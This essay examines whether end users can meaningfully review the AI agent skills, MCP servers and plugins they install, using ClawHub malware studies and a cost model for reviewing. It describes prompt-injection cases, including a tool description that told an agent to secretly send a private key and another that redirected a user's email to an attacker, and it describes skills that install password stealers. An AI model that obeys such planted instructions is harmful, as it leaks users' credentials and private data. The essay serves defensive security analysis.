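# Whether end users can meaningfully review the AI agent extensions they install

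## What agent extensions are and what reviewing one involves

An AI agent is an AI model that acts for a user by calling tools, running commands, and reading or changing files and accounts. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, works on a programmer's files. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that went viral in early 2026, runs on the user's computer and takes requests through chat apps such as Telegram and Slack.

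Agent extensions are third-party skills, MCP servers or plugins that users add to expand what an agent can do. Strangers often write these extensions, which operate with the user's own access to files, accounts and money. Platforms check some extensions but commonly leave the last check to the user. The rule in OpenClaw's manual page *Skills* is "Treat third-party skills as untrusted code. Read them before enabling." Whether users can follow that rule depends first on what there is to read.

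### Skills, MCP servers and plugins

In ordinary software, code determines behaviour, but an agent also acts on the output of a model. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes this output as a control signal, because when the model outputs a request to run a shell command, the surrounding program runs it. Any text that reaches the model's context, the material it uses to choose its next step, can therefore change what the computer does. Every kind of extension adds text to that context, and some also add code.

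A skill is a folder built around SKILL.md, a file of plain-language instructions that opens with a name and a one-line description. The folder may also hold scripts and reference documents. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), a study of OpenClaw's public registry ClawHub, contrasts skills with software libraries, which supply code for other programs to call. A skill may contain no code and still have real effects, because its instructions shape which actions the agent picks and in what order.

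An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. When the agent's software connects, it asks the server for a list of tools. The server returns a tool description for each one, which explains what the tool does and how to use it. The software then places these descriptions in the model's context. When the model calls a tool, the server runs its own code and sends back a result. The server may run on a company's machines or on the user's laptop. Anthropic's *Use plugins in Claude* warns that a server on the user's laptop has the same permissions as any other program the user runs.

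A plugin can bundle several skills and MCP servers into one installation, along with sub-agents that handle parts of the main agent's task and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments. Bundling is convenient, but it makes it harder to list everything that is installed. Anthropic cautions Claude Code users that a project's own MCP configuration file does not list every server a session can load, because plugins can add more.

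### One calendar skill, from store page to model

A hypothetical skill called calendar-tidy is advertised as finding double bookings and proposing new times. Its author has published it on ClawHub and also packaged it as a plugin for Claude Code.

A user first sees an extension on its store page, before the model has processed any of it. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, a careful user should check the audit status, the risk level, any findings, and the required credentials and permissions, then the owner, source, version, changelog, downloads and stars. The guidance also says that an audit is no guarantee. Much of the other information is often missing. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of ClawHub listings had neither a star nor a comment in June 2026.

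Installation can be very quick. In the Claude app, the user clicks "Add", according to Anthropic's *Browse skills, connectors, and plugins in one directory*. Claude Code shows more information. According to Anthropic's *Discover plugins*, the install command opens a pane with the plugin's description and, in many cases, a list headed "Will install". For calendar-tidy, the list might show one skill and one MCP server. The user then chooses whether the plugin applies to every project on the machine, to everyone working in one code repository, or only to the user in that repository. Some plugins from outside Anthropic's own marketplaces show only a notice that the components will be discovered at installation. The list names the parts, but the user has to open separate files to read the instructions inside them. The model has not yet read those files at this stage.

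At the start of the next session, the model receives the first part of calendar-tidy, its name and description. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes how the name and description of every installed skill are added to the model's standing instructions. Anthropic estimates that they take up about 100 tokens (words or parts of words) per skill. The user sees a line in a settings list with a brief description and an on/off switch.

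Then the user types "sort out my Thursday". The model judges that the request fits the description, and only now does the whole SKILL.md enter its context. It might look like this:

```
name: calendar-tidy
description: Finds double bookings and proposes new times.

1. Read the next 14 days of events, with attendees and notes.
2. Save a copy to the sync service using scripts/backup.py.
3. Propose new times. Move any event that seems flexible.
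4. If an event has a booking link, follow the steps on that page.
```

The user sees a tidier Thursday schedule and may also see a permission prompt, a dialog asking them to allow or deny an action. Anthropic's *How we approach security* explains that in Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it edits files or runs commands that can change the system, and the user can approve once or from then on. But the prompt is about the command, and the line of SKILL.md that led to it may not appear on the screen.

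The second instruction in calendar-tidy could be a sensible safeguard or a way to steal the user's calendar, depending on where the script sends the copy. The fourth has the agent take instructions from a web page that is not in the folder. The description mentions neither. Anthropic's help page for ordinary users, *Use skills in Claude*, asks anyone installing a skill from a less trusted source to read the bundled files first, with particular attention to code dependencies, images, scripts, and instructions to contact outside network sources. For this small skill, that means reading SKILL.md, the script, any software the script pulls in, and the booking page, and only SKILL.md is sure to be in plain English.

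### Why installing is different from running a script

A script downloaded from a stranger is also risky, because it runs with the user's permissions and can wipe a disk. But the script has to contain the command that does the damage, and a programmer can search for it. A skill can contain just the instruction "let the attendees know" and leave the agent to decide how.

Snyk (2026), a software-security company that audited agent skills, lists what a skill inherits on OpenClaw, even if its text mentions none of it: shell access, permission to read and write files, credentials stored on the machine, the ability to send messages by email, Slack or WhatsApp, and a memory that persists between sessions. Xiong and Zhang conclude that identical text can carry different capabilities on different installations. For example, calendar-tidy only provides advice about meetings in a chat window with no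 accounts connected, but if the agent has access to the user's mailbox, the same text can lead it to send mail to the user's contacts. A reviewer therefore has to know both what the skill calls for and what this particular agent can do.

A harmless trial run is also weak evidence that a skill will be harmless the next time, and weaker than it would be for a script. Most scripts do the same thing whenever they are given the same inputs. With a skill, the model decides whether the skill is relevant, which of its files to open, and how to interpret phrases like "seems flexible", and those decisions can vary between runs. Anthropic presents some of this variation as an advantage, describing a research skill that produces a Word document in one of its apps and a data breakdown in Excel.

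The user's permission also lasts longer than it would for a script, which normally runs and ends. An enabled skill stays available until the user switches it off, and a plugin installed at the widest scope is available in every project on the machine. The model can use either one months later without the user naming it, and the publisher may have changed its contents by then.

### Instructions the user never sees

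Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it, with the aim of making the model act against its user's wishes. The text can be in an email, on a web page, or inside an extension. Anthropic's help page lists prompt injection and data exfiltration, the copying of private data to an outsider, as the two most significant risks of skills.

Tool descriptions are an especially good hiding place for malicious instructions. In its *MCP Security Notification* (2025), the security firm Invariant Labs described an MCP server it built in April 2025 with a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description began with an innocent summary, followed by instructions for the model to read a configuration file and a private login key, pass both along in a spare input field, and not mention doing so. Cursor, a popular coding agent, followed these instructions when the researchers connected it to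 the server. It asked the user to confirm the tool call, but its dialog showed a simplified summary, and even the expanded view left out the stolen key.

A second experiment connected an agent to a trusted server that could send email and a malicious one that offered only another adding tool. The adding tool's description claimed that all email had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. The agent then used the trusted tool to send the user's mail to the attacker, although the user had named a different recipient. The malicious tool never had to run. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* points out that tool descriptions enter the model's context when a server connects, so they are already there before a user can review the first tool call.

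These demonstrations, which researchers built and ran against the software of spring 2025, show that the attack works but not how common it is. Invariant Labs proposed that agents show users the full description and mark which parts are meant for the model. Users can already open the folder that holds a skill's text, but they can see a remote server's tool descriptions only if the agent's software displays them. The proposal would close that gap, but it would also give users more to read.

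### ClawHub's growth and the February 2026 campaign

There are already many extensions to review. By Xiong and Zhang's count, ClawHub grew from 33,399 listings on 20 March 2026 to 65,175 on 22 June, a rise of 95%. Growth then slowed, and there were 68,096 listings by mid-July. Snyk reported that in early February, publishing required only a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account, with no security review.

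Checking whether a skill touches anything sensitive does little to help users tell harmful skills from useful ones, because most skills show signs of doing so. Xiong and Zhang searched the text of 64,324 skills for signs of twelve kinds of privileged action and found at least one in 85% of them. About 58% showed signs of running shell commands and 57% of using the network. The search matched wording and file settings, so it measures how often skills mention such powers, not how often they abuse them.

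Attackers targeted the registry early. At the start of February 2026, an OpenClaw agent working with Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, audited every skill then on ClawHub. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports 341 malicious skills among 2,857, each validated by Yomtov, and traces 335 of them to what appears to be a single campaign. On 2 February, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal separately reported hundreds of actively malicious OpenClaw skills in *From Automation to Infection* (2026).

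Each malicious skill had professional-looking documentation with a "Prerequisites" section that told the user to install something else first. On Windows this was a password-protected archive, which automatic virus scanners can't look inside. On a Mac the user had to paste a command into the terminal that downloaded a program for stealing passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The skills were disguised as tools people wanted, such as wallet trackers, YouTube tools and automatic updaters. Another 17 claimed to connect Gmail, Calendar, Sheets and Drive, and someone looking for a skill to tidy their calendar that week could have found one of them.

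Six skills outside the campaign used other techniques. Two of them were working search tools for a prediction market, with a backdoor around line 180 of otherwise ordinary code. The backdoor opened when the user ran a normal search.

### How many skills are malicious

Published estimates range from about one in 600 to about one in six. The gap comes mostly from what each team counted, and where.

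| Source | Where and when | What counts | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | ClawHub, early February 2026 | Skills judged malicious | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Koi, update | ClawHub, 16 February 2026 | Skills judged malicious | 824 of over 10,700 | about 7.7% |
| Snyk | ClawHub and skills.sh, February 2026 | Malicious payload confirmed by a person | 76 of 3,984 | 1.9% |
| Snyk | Same skills | At least one critical security issue | 534 of 3,984 | 13.4% |
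| Snyk | Same skills | Any security flaw | 1,467 of 3,984 | 36.8% |

Snyk confirmed 76 malicious payloads, although the headline of its report gives the number as 1,467. The larger figure includes skills whose authors carelessly left a password in the text and skills that only fetch web pages. The highest estimate comes from Bitdefender Labs, which found malicious payloads in roughly 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed from the first weeks, according to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks.

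The lowest figure comes from the strictest test. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two other registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. An automatic search for suspicious patterns flagged 4,287 of them. The team ran each flagged skill in an isolated environment stocked with fake credentials, and 762 did something that called for a closer look. Two researchers examined those by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the full collection. They counted a skill as malicious only if it showed harmful behaviour, such as stealing credentials or hiding an undocumented function, and its construction suggested intent rather than a mistake. The figure is a minimum, because the team never ran the 94,093 unflagged skills, and an attack that waited longer than the 60-second limit on each run could have escaped notice.

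A single attacker can change these figures substantially. Excluding one large campaign, Koi's first audit found six malicious skills, about 0.2% of the registry, which is close to the rate Liu and colleagues measured elsewhere. One actor also produced 54% of the confirmed cases in their data. Attacks are scattered and few most of the time but sometimes come in bursts, so no single rate describes them well. The burst in February 2026 accounted for more than a tenth of the skills on ClawHub.

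These numbers are shares of listings. They do not measure the chance that a particular installation goes wrong, because people install some listings much more often than others. The most popular tenth of ClawHub's skills accounts for 47% of downloads.

### What a meaningful review requires

A review of calendar-tidy is meaningful if the user looks at what matters, can tell dangerous from safe better than by guessing, and reaches a verdict that still applies to what later runs. All three are necessary. An expert who clicks "Add" without opening the folder hasn't reviewed the extension. A conscientious beginner may read every line of backup.py and still not know whether it is safe. A sound judgement of Monday's version doesn't protect the user from a harmful change made on Friday.

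A user can be right about most extensions without being able to tell dangerous ones from safe ones. At the rate of dangerous extensions Liu and colleagues found, a person who approves everything is right 99.8% of the time. Even on ClawHub in the worst week of February, a user who approved randomly chosen skills without reviewing them would have been right 88% of the time. A long record of installations without trouble is therefore not evidence of good judgment. The test is whether a user rejects dangerous extensions more often than safe ones. Someone who rejects half of each loses useful tools without showing any ability to distinguish between the two.

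How much of an extension a person can review also depends on their technical background. Skills are available on Claude's free plan, so their users include many people with no software background. These users can read the four instructions in calendar-tidy and might well wonder about the booking link, but they cannot understand the script. The automatic check described in Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* is limited to Enterprise customers, so it does not help someone with a personal account. It also does not cover MCP servers.

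Developers can read the script, but they are also the people most likely to install something that has a bad line among hundreds of lines of working code, as in the two prediction-market tools. Security specialists know to look past the installation steps, and when they want to be sure, they also test what the extension does. Liu and colleagues logged network connections and file access while each suspect skill ran, then compared its behavior with its documentation. Few people will set up an isolated machine with fake passwords to run this kind of test on an everyday extension such as a calendar tool.

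Which group a user belongs to depends on the task. Trail of Bits observes that people tend to consult AI assistants at the edge of their own expertise, where they are poorly placed to spot a harmful addition to unfamiliar code. A developer who could analyze a malicious build tool in minutes may be installing a skill for tax returns, or one in a programming language they have never used, precisely because they do not know how to do the work.

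## The case for leaving the decision to the user

Users of the main agents get much the same advice whatever their background, which is to install extensions from sources they trust and read anything else before using it. The companies that give this advice rarely argue for it. The best defence of it combines four claims. Skills are plain text, which even a non-programmer can read. Only the user knows what the task is and how much risk it justifies. An open registry has no gatekeeper to delay useful work or decide who may publish. And not everyone has to read carefully, because a few people who do can warn the rest.

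### What platforms ask of users

Anthropic applies its advice about less trusted sources even to skills shared by a colleague. Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, a page for developers, defines trusted sources as "those you created yourself or obtained from Anthropic". By that definition, users need to audit nearly everything on ClawHub, looking for anything that does not fit a skill's stated purpose.

According to OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT*, users should review a skill and make sure they trust its source before they upload it. ChatGPT then scans the skill and blocks it if it appears risky. Most skills become available at once, but some require the user to look at further information first. OpenAI says the scan "should not replace your own review, policies, or judgment". Similarly, OpenAI has reviewed plugins that carry its "OpenAI Verified" badge for quality, reliability and usefulness, but still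 expects organisations to do their own security review.

Anthropic's scanner can return a warning when it cannot fully verify a skill. The user can acknowledge the warning and continue, but Anthropic advises doing so only if they trust the source. TechRadar's *What are OpenClaw Skills?* has also brought OpenClaw's rule about untrusted code to a general audience, and it stresses that OpenClaw's warning is not boilerplate.

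OpenAI gives nearly the opposite advice to companies that build products on its models. Its developer guide warns them against letting consumers browse an open catalogue and attach whatever skills they like, because this raises the risk of prompt injection, data theft and destructive actions. The guide says they should inspect the skills themselves and tie each one to a particular use.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. ChatGPT offers skills on business, healthcare and education plans, and administrators on the Enterprise and Edu plans can turn off uploading. The ChatGPT users who make the decision usually have an organisation to support them. People using Claude's free plan or OpenClaw make the same decision without an administrator, and OpenAI's advice to developers is an argument against leaving it to them.

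### What the 2026 guides ask

Several guides from 2026 explain how to read a skill properly. *Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026) treats a skill as a software dependency and concludes that a third-party skill "should be read in full before it is used". A full reading includes checking each script, reference document and outside web page against what the skill is supposed to do.

The checklist in Soldani's *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) is longer. It covers the tools a skill pre-approves, the shell commands in its text, the software it installs, the files it reads or writes, and its use of credentials. It also includes two items that a beginner could check: whether the description is so broad that the skill will load for unrelated tasks, and whether any instruction discourages review or hides output. Soldani warns that stars, download counts and official-sounding names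 are not a security review, and asks users to repeat the check after every update. For plugins, the handbook lists nine steps, including testing the plugin in a disposable environment and recording exactly which version the user reviewed.

Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* lists eight review steps for administrators, including running the scripts in an isolated environment, listing every command the skill calls for, and checking where its links lead. It also advises against authors reviewing their own skills. The consultancy Team400 (2026) recommends a lighter review, in which readers read all of a skill's source, and estimates that this takes five minutes for most skills.

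These lists direct attention to the right places. Someone using Soldani's to review calendar-tidy would look at the backup script and the booking page, though only a person who understands code could judge the script.

Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026) wrote *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* for people who cannot review skills themselves. They argue that such users can take a meaningful part in their own protection. The platforms ask users to read skills, and this is the only one of these guides that leaves that step out. Instead, they advise users to install only from ClawHub, let an automatic checker called Skill Vetter screen each skill, make backups and confirm risky actions. Skill Vetter is itself a skill on ClawHub, so users begin by trusting one extension they have not read.

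### Skills as plain text

MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building agents, argues that because skills are text files, occasionally with some light code, anyone can open one before installing it and see exactly what it tells the model. This is an advantage over a phone app, which arrives as compiled code that almost none of its users can read. Anthropic's *What are skills?* says that a simple skill needs no coding, only instructions in Markdown, a lightly formatted kind of text. People who could write a skill should be able to read one.

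The argument for leaving the decision to the user is strong for a skill that consists only of instructions. It is weaker for a skill with scripts, and it hardly applies to a remote MCP server, whose tool descriptions the user may never see. Usually neither the user nor the agent reads a skill's scripts. Claude normally runs a bundled script and receives only its output, without loading the code into its context.

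Even the plain-language part may not tell readers what they need to know. *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications* (Wen, 2026) examined the SKILL.md files of 878 cybersecurity skills from five collections on the code-hosting site GitHub. A program searched each file for headings and phrases that would help a reader understand the skill in one of four ways.

| Aid to understanding | What it tells the reader | Files with signs of it |
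|---|---|---|
| Operational basis | The inputs, tools or other prerequisites the skill relies on | 809 (92.1%) |
| Output contract | The kind of result to expect | 553 (63.0%) |
| Boundary disclosure | What the skill does not cover | 451 (51.4%) |
| Example | A sample task, input or expected result | 167 (19.0%) |
| All four together | | 20 (2.3%) |

Nearly all the files state what a skill needs, but few give a concrete example of it in use. Only 20 files have all four aids (last row), and the rarity of examples does not fully explain that low count. If authors had included each aid independently of the others, about 50 files would have had all four.

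Wen used a program to code the text and did not involve readers. Wen also did not check the coding against human judgement, and treats the shares as approximate. The share of files with a worked example may be lower than 19%, because the rules were fairly generous and could count a heading such as "Usage" as an example. Cybersecurity skills may also be harder to explain than a skill that tidies a calendar.

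For six of the skills, all of which search network logs for signs of an attack, Wen made small artificial log files and asked whether SKILL.md alone gave enough information to plan a first test: what to put in, what should come out and what to check. The text was sufficient for the only skill that included a sample result. For the other five, Wen had to open the code to find details such as the command to run, the fields in the output or the expected log format. Six skills are too few to support a general claim, but in these five the plain text left out things the user needed, even though it was easy to open.

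None of the four aids is evidence that a skill is safe. The malicious skills in February's ClawHub campaign had professional-looking documentation, and an attacker can write a good example as easily as anyone else. The aids matter for safety because readers who follow the guides have to compare a skill's behaviour with its purpose, which is difficult when the purpose is vague. Almost half of Wen's files showed no sign of stating any limits. Experiments with readers, such as a classroom study of skill evaluation, could test whether better descriptions would lead people to better verdicts.

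Defenders of user review can answer that these are writing faults, which authors could fix without changing the format. A registry could require a worked example and a statement of limits. Until then, a user who insisted on an example would have to reject about four in five of the skills in Wen's sample.

### The user's task and the acceptable risk

An outside reviewer can find out where calendar-tidy sends its copy of the calendar, but not whether the user minds. Someone whose calendar holds football practice and dentist appointments may accept a backup on a stranger's server, while a lawyer with client names in every entry probably would not. The user is also better placed than the reviewer to know which accounts a skill could reach, because its powers depend on the installation.

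ClawHub's own audit pages leave users to decide whether they trust a skill's provider. ClawHub's *Openai* covers a skill that connects an agent to an OpenAI account through a company called Membrane. The audit found no evidence of hidden or malicious behaviour, but it still advises people to install the skill only if they trust Membrane and want it to manage access to their account, which no scanner can determine.

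The advice in ClawHub's *Chatgpt Consultation* is more mixed. This skill can send a user's questions to ChatGPT through a logged-in browser. ClawHub recommends using it only for questions that are not sensitive, which any user can do. It also recommends avoiding the included script until someone replaces an unsafe shell command with "safe argument passing" and supplies some missing files for review. Few people outside software could tell whether the author had done that.

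Users therefore have a good claim to the final choice because they know the task, but that knowledge is not enough for them to establish the facts the choice depends on. A platform could find out where the script sends the data, tell the user in one sentence, and still leave the decision to them. People also need some idea of what could go wrong before they can say how much risk they accept. Zheng and colleagues put lack of risk awareness first among the obstacles non-technical users face. Such a user may know that losing control of their email would be a disaster without knowing that a calendar skill could cause it.

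An extension can also put people other than the user at risk. Calendar-tidy copies the names of everyone the user is due to meet, and none of them agreed to the installation.

### Registries without a gatekeeper

Checking extensions before publication delays both their release and later updates. Organisations that use Claude can require a review before a skill enters their internal library. Anthropic explains that when the skill's author publishes a new version, everyone stays on the old one until a reviewer approves the change. This delays repairs as well as harmful updates. If one colleague shares a skill directly with another instead, the recipient gets the new version the next time they use it.

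On a public registry the workload is much larger. ClawHub grew by about 350 listings a day in the spring of 2026. At Team400's five minutes per skill, reading the new listings would have taken about five people working full time. At an hour per skill, a more realistic estimate if reviewers run scripts in isolation, it would have taken about sixty. Updates would have added to both figures, since Xiong and Zhang found that 41% of listings had more than one version.

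This arithmetic is a problem for the defenders. If a sound review takes five minutes, a registry could do it once for everybody. If it takes an hour, the gatekeeper's delay becomes a serious objection, but each user would also have to spend an hour on every skill they install. The defenders would have to show that users can get by with a less thorough check, perhaps because they know their own circumstances, before they could object to the gatekeeper's workload while calling the user's light.

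Regardless of these numbers, whoever approves extensions has the power to favour its own products or shut out a competitor. For example, Anthropic offers its definition of a trusted source as advice, so users can still install what they like. If that definition were enforced, Anthropic would be the only outside supplier of skills for its own agent. An open registry, by contrast, lets an unknown author publish without asking permission.

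Two facts limit this argument. Anthropic has published the skill format as an open standard, so an author rejected by one store can offer the same skill elsewhere, if users' agents accept skills from other sources. The danger comes mainly from a store that is the only way for authors to reach users, and much less from one that operates alongside open registries. The operator of an open registry also has considerable power over what outsiders can inspect. Xiong and Zhang had been using a public archive of ClawHub's skill files, which became inaccessible between March and June 2026 and was still unavailable in mid-July.

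### A few careful readers

Defenders of user review can accept that most people will not read what they install. Kapner (2026), in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, writes that most developers install Claude Code plugins without looking at any of the source code, but gives no figures. Open-source software has long had many more users than people who read its code. Not everyone has to read the code carefully, because one person who finds a backdoor and reports it can protect thousands who would never have looked.

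Yomtov, a security researcher, audited ClawHub in February 2026, and Koi could publicise the findings through its own report. An ordinary user who notices something wrong, by contrast, needs a place to report it where the next user will see it.

ClawHub shows little sign of ordinary users doing this. Apart from the 77.86% of listings with neither a star nor a comment, most had only stars. Xiong and Zhang found comments on just 1.72% of listings in June. People may still have read the skills without comments, because a reader who finds nothing wrong has little reason to write, but a star doesn't prove that anyone read the skill. A more serious problem for the argument is that ClawHub's pages had stopped showing comments by then, so a user who discovered a backdoor could no longer warn the next visitor with a comment on the skill's page.

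Among skills with neither a star nor a comment, 84.34% (42,160 skills) showed signs of at least one privileged capability, almost the same as the 85.06% for all readable skills.

A skill with such signs is not necessarily dangerous, since a web address in its text could be enough to count as network access. Skills with comments showed signs of slightly more kinds of capability on average than skills with no feedback (2.92 against 2.32), so there is no evidence here that users overlook the most powerful skills in particular. Still, tens of thousands of skills would justify a careful look and have no visible sign of having received one.

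The defenders' best reply is that most of these skills hardly matter, because few people download them. The top 10% of listings took 46.93% of downloads, and the top 1% alone took 21.36%. The top 1% is about 650 skills, which one person could read in around 55 hours at five minutes each. That would cover about a fifth of the registry's downloads. A handful of volunteers could therefore review the skills that most need scrutiny.

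The reply shows that the job is feasible, but not that anyone is doing it. About 1,100 listings had a comment in June. Even if all of them had been in the most popular tenth, more than four-fifths of that tenth would have had no comments. Skills outside the top tenth also matter, since they accounted for over half of ClawHub's 62 million downloads. An attacker can also publish many obscure skills instead of a popular one. February's campaign used 335 listings, and volunteers who started with the most downloaded skills might have taken a long time to reach many of them.

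## The case for taking the decision off the user

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued that users who ignore security advice are usually making a sound economic decision, because the effort of following it outweighs the harm it prevents. The paper predates AI agents, but its argument offers an explanation other than carelessness for why people install extensions without reading them. On that view, better advice about reading extensions will not help much. Either someone else has to check them, or an unchecked extension has to be able to do less damage.

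### Herley's argument

Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year, and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. Averaged over all users, that is six minutes a year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes each user longer than that to follow therefore takes more time than it saves, even if it stops every attack.

Herley applied this reasoning to phishing, in which criminals imitate a bank's website to collect passwords. About 0.37% of users fell victim each year. At ten hours lost per victim, the average loss was 2.2 minutes per user per year. Checking web addresses for one minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as much.

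The general rule is that advice does more good than harm only if

ΔCost < Δp × H

where ΔCost is the extra effort, Δp is the reduction in the chance of becoming a victim, and H is the harm a victim suffers. Herley's complaint was that security experts treat the user's time as free and describe the worst case, which hardly anyone experiences. Herley did not think the advice was false. Strong passwords are better than weak ones. But advisers should find out how often each attack succeeds, retire outdated advice, and aim the rest at the people most at risk.

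Users check an extension once per installation but check web addresses every day, so the effort of checking extensions needs a separate estimate.

### The cost of reading

Privacy policies are the best-known example of a text that everyone is supposed to read before agreeing to it. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, McDonald and Cranor (2008) estimated how long Americans would need to read them and what that time would be worth. The median policy among 75 popular websites had 2,514 words, which takes ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The average user visited an estimated 1,462 sites a year, so reading each site's policy once would take 244 hours. McDonald and Cranor valued time at home at a quarter of the average wage ($4.48 an hour) and time at work at twice the wage ($35.86). By that measure, the reading time was worth $3,534 per person and $781 billion nationally, when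 the American online advertising market was worth about $21 billion.

A typical skill is shorter than a privacy policy. *SkillsBench* (2026), a project that tests how much skills help agents, measured about 767,000 skills and found a median length of roughly 1,200 tokens for SKILL.md and 1,800 for the whole folder. At three words for every four tokens, a person could read the median folder in five to six minutes. The skill format recommends keeping the body of SKILL.md to no more than 500 lines and under 5,000 tokens, according to *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026). A file at the token limit would take 15 minutes to read.

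A few skills are far longer. Among the 11,497 software-engineering skills in *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), the longest SKILL.md has 37,499 tokens and would take nearly two hours to read. The largest folder in the SkillsBench sample is over 1.6 gigabytes, more than anyone could read.

All these times are based on reading speeds for ordinary prose. Understanding the text takes longer, and code takes longer still. When McDonald and Cranor asked people five questions about a privacy policy of typical length, people took a median of 23 to 24 minutes, more than twice the time needed to read the policy.

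### When a review pays

For a single extension, Herley's rule becomes

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the extension is malicious, d is the chance that the user detects this, L is the loss if the user installs it anyway, and c is the cost of reading. The product p × d is the reduction in risk that reading buys.

As an illustration, let p be 1%, an assumption within the wide range of published estimates. Let d be 29%, the share of malicious MCP servers that participants identified in a user study by Song, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Protocol*. Let c be $10, which buys about 17 minutes at McDonald and Cranor's rate for work. If the loss is $500, the expected benefit of reading is

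0.01 × 0.29 × $500 = $1.45

The user spends $10 to save $1.45. Reading breaks even only when the loss reaches about $3,450.

The break-even loss falls sharply as p rises. It is about $21,550 at the 0.16% that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious, and about $290 at the 11.9% that Koi found on ClawHub in early February 2026. Herley's argument was therefore weakest on ClawHub during the worst of the attacks, although a user would have needed to know an attack was under way.

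The cost of reading matters almost as much. The table keeps p at 1% and d at 29% and uses values of time from 2008, which are low compared with today's wages.

| Review | Time | Cost at home | Cost at work | Break-even loss at home | Break-even loss at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median SKILL.md | 3.6 minutes | $0.27 | $2.15 | $90 | $740 |
| Median folder | 5.4 minutes | $0.40 | $3.23 | $140 | $1,110 |
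| SKILL.md at the recommended limit | 15 minutes | $1.12 | $8.97 | $390 | $3,090 |
| One-hour review | 60 minutes | $4.48 | $35.86 | $1,540 | $12,370 |

These figures favour reading a short skill at home, since a potential loss of $140 is enough to justify the review. But they assume that every review catches 29% of malicious extensions, whether it takes four minutes or an hour. A person who opens only SKILL.md will miss a backdoor in a script, while an hour with an isolated test machine should reveal more. The table therefore probably overstates the short review's catch rate, which is partly why that review looks worthwhile. If an hour-long review at work caught 90%, it would break even at a potential loss of about $3,980.

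The number of extensions is less of an obstacle to reviewing them than the number of websites was to reading privacy policies. Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) reports that about half of developers had an MCP server installed, and that the top 1% of those ran 13 or more at once. Thirteen reviews at $10 each cost $130 and take under four hours, compared with 244 hours for privacy policies. Each extension has its own risk and review cost, so installing more does not change the break-even loss for any one of them. But more reviews take more attention, which Herley thought was so limited that a new security task usually displaces an old one.

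Updates are a bigger problem. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) tracked 7,959 SKILL.md files and found that at least 40% had been revised. The revised files had a median of two revisions, and 55% of revisions altered a rule or procedure, so a user can't assume that an update only fixes spelling. Reading the original and two updates in full would raise c to $30 and the break-even loss to about $10,340, if the overall chance of an attack stayed at 1%.

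Some skills change much more often. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) sampled 84,200 skills that already had several changes on record and found that 4% had changed more than 20 times since creation. Reading one of these skills and 20 updates to it would cost $210, which only a loss above $72,000 would justify. These are upper estimates, because a tool that highlighted the changed lines would make re-reading cheaper, and 83.1% of successive changes came within a week of each other, so several may reach the user as one update. Each update also gives attackers a new opportunity, which raises p and makes reading more worthwhile.

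### Large losses, different users and wrong refusals

A skill inherits the agent's access, so the loss L can be much larger than the skill's purpose suggests. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) calls this mismatch the consent gap. The loss from a malicious calendar-tidy skill could include the user's mailbox, files and savings.

Rare, large losses can dominate the average. Suppose 99 out of 100 malicious skills cost their victim $100, and the last one empties an account holding $500,000. The average loss is $5,099, which is above the break-even point of $3,450, although nearly every victim loses only $100. Herley objected to advice based on the worst case alone, but this calculation weights the worst case by its probability, and the average still exceeds the break-even point. L is also the least certain number in the calculation, so the break-even figure isn't reliable to the nearest hundred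 dollars.

Even when L is large enough to make review worth the user's time, review leaves most of the risk in place. If the loss is $50,000, an unread extension carries an expected loss of $500. Reading it costs $10 and removes $145 of that, leaving $355. This is a better argument for moving the decision than Herley's, because it applies even when reading is worth the cost.

Users also differ in every term except p, and in p too if some of them install only from colleagues. A security specialist who spends $20 of time and catches 80% of malicious extensions breaks even when the potential loss is $2,500. For a beginner who cannot recognise an attack hidden in a script, d is close to zero for that attack, so reading is not worthwhile even when the potential loss is large. A student trying out an agent with an empty test account has little to lose. Advice to read everything therefore suits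 the specialist but wastes the beginner's and the student's time.

The simple formula also leaves out the cost of rejecting a safe extension. Adding it gives

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × V

where f is the chance that the user rejects a safe extension and V is what the user loses by going without it. If f is 10% and V is $50, the extra cost is $4.95 per review, and the break-even loss rises from about $3,450 to about $5,160. V will be smaller if another extension does the same job.

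Without this term, someone who refused every extension would count as a perfect reviewer, with d at 100%. *RuntimeTickets* (2026), a proposal for limiting what skills can do, avoids this mistake by counting a defence as successful only if it stops the malicious skill's harm and also lets a harmless twin of that skill do its job. The same standard should apply to any store or scanner that decides for the user.

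### Who could decide instead

Store operators and auditors can specialise in reviewing extensions, and one review can serve many users. Anthropic runs a directory of third-party MCP servers on this basis. Under its policy, Anthropic reviews each server when the developer submits it and continues to review it afterwards, checking safety, security and compatibility with other servers.

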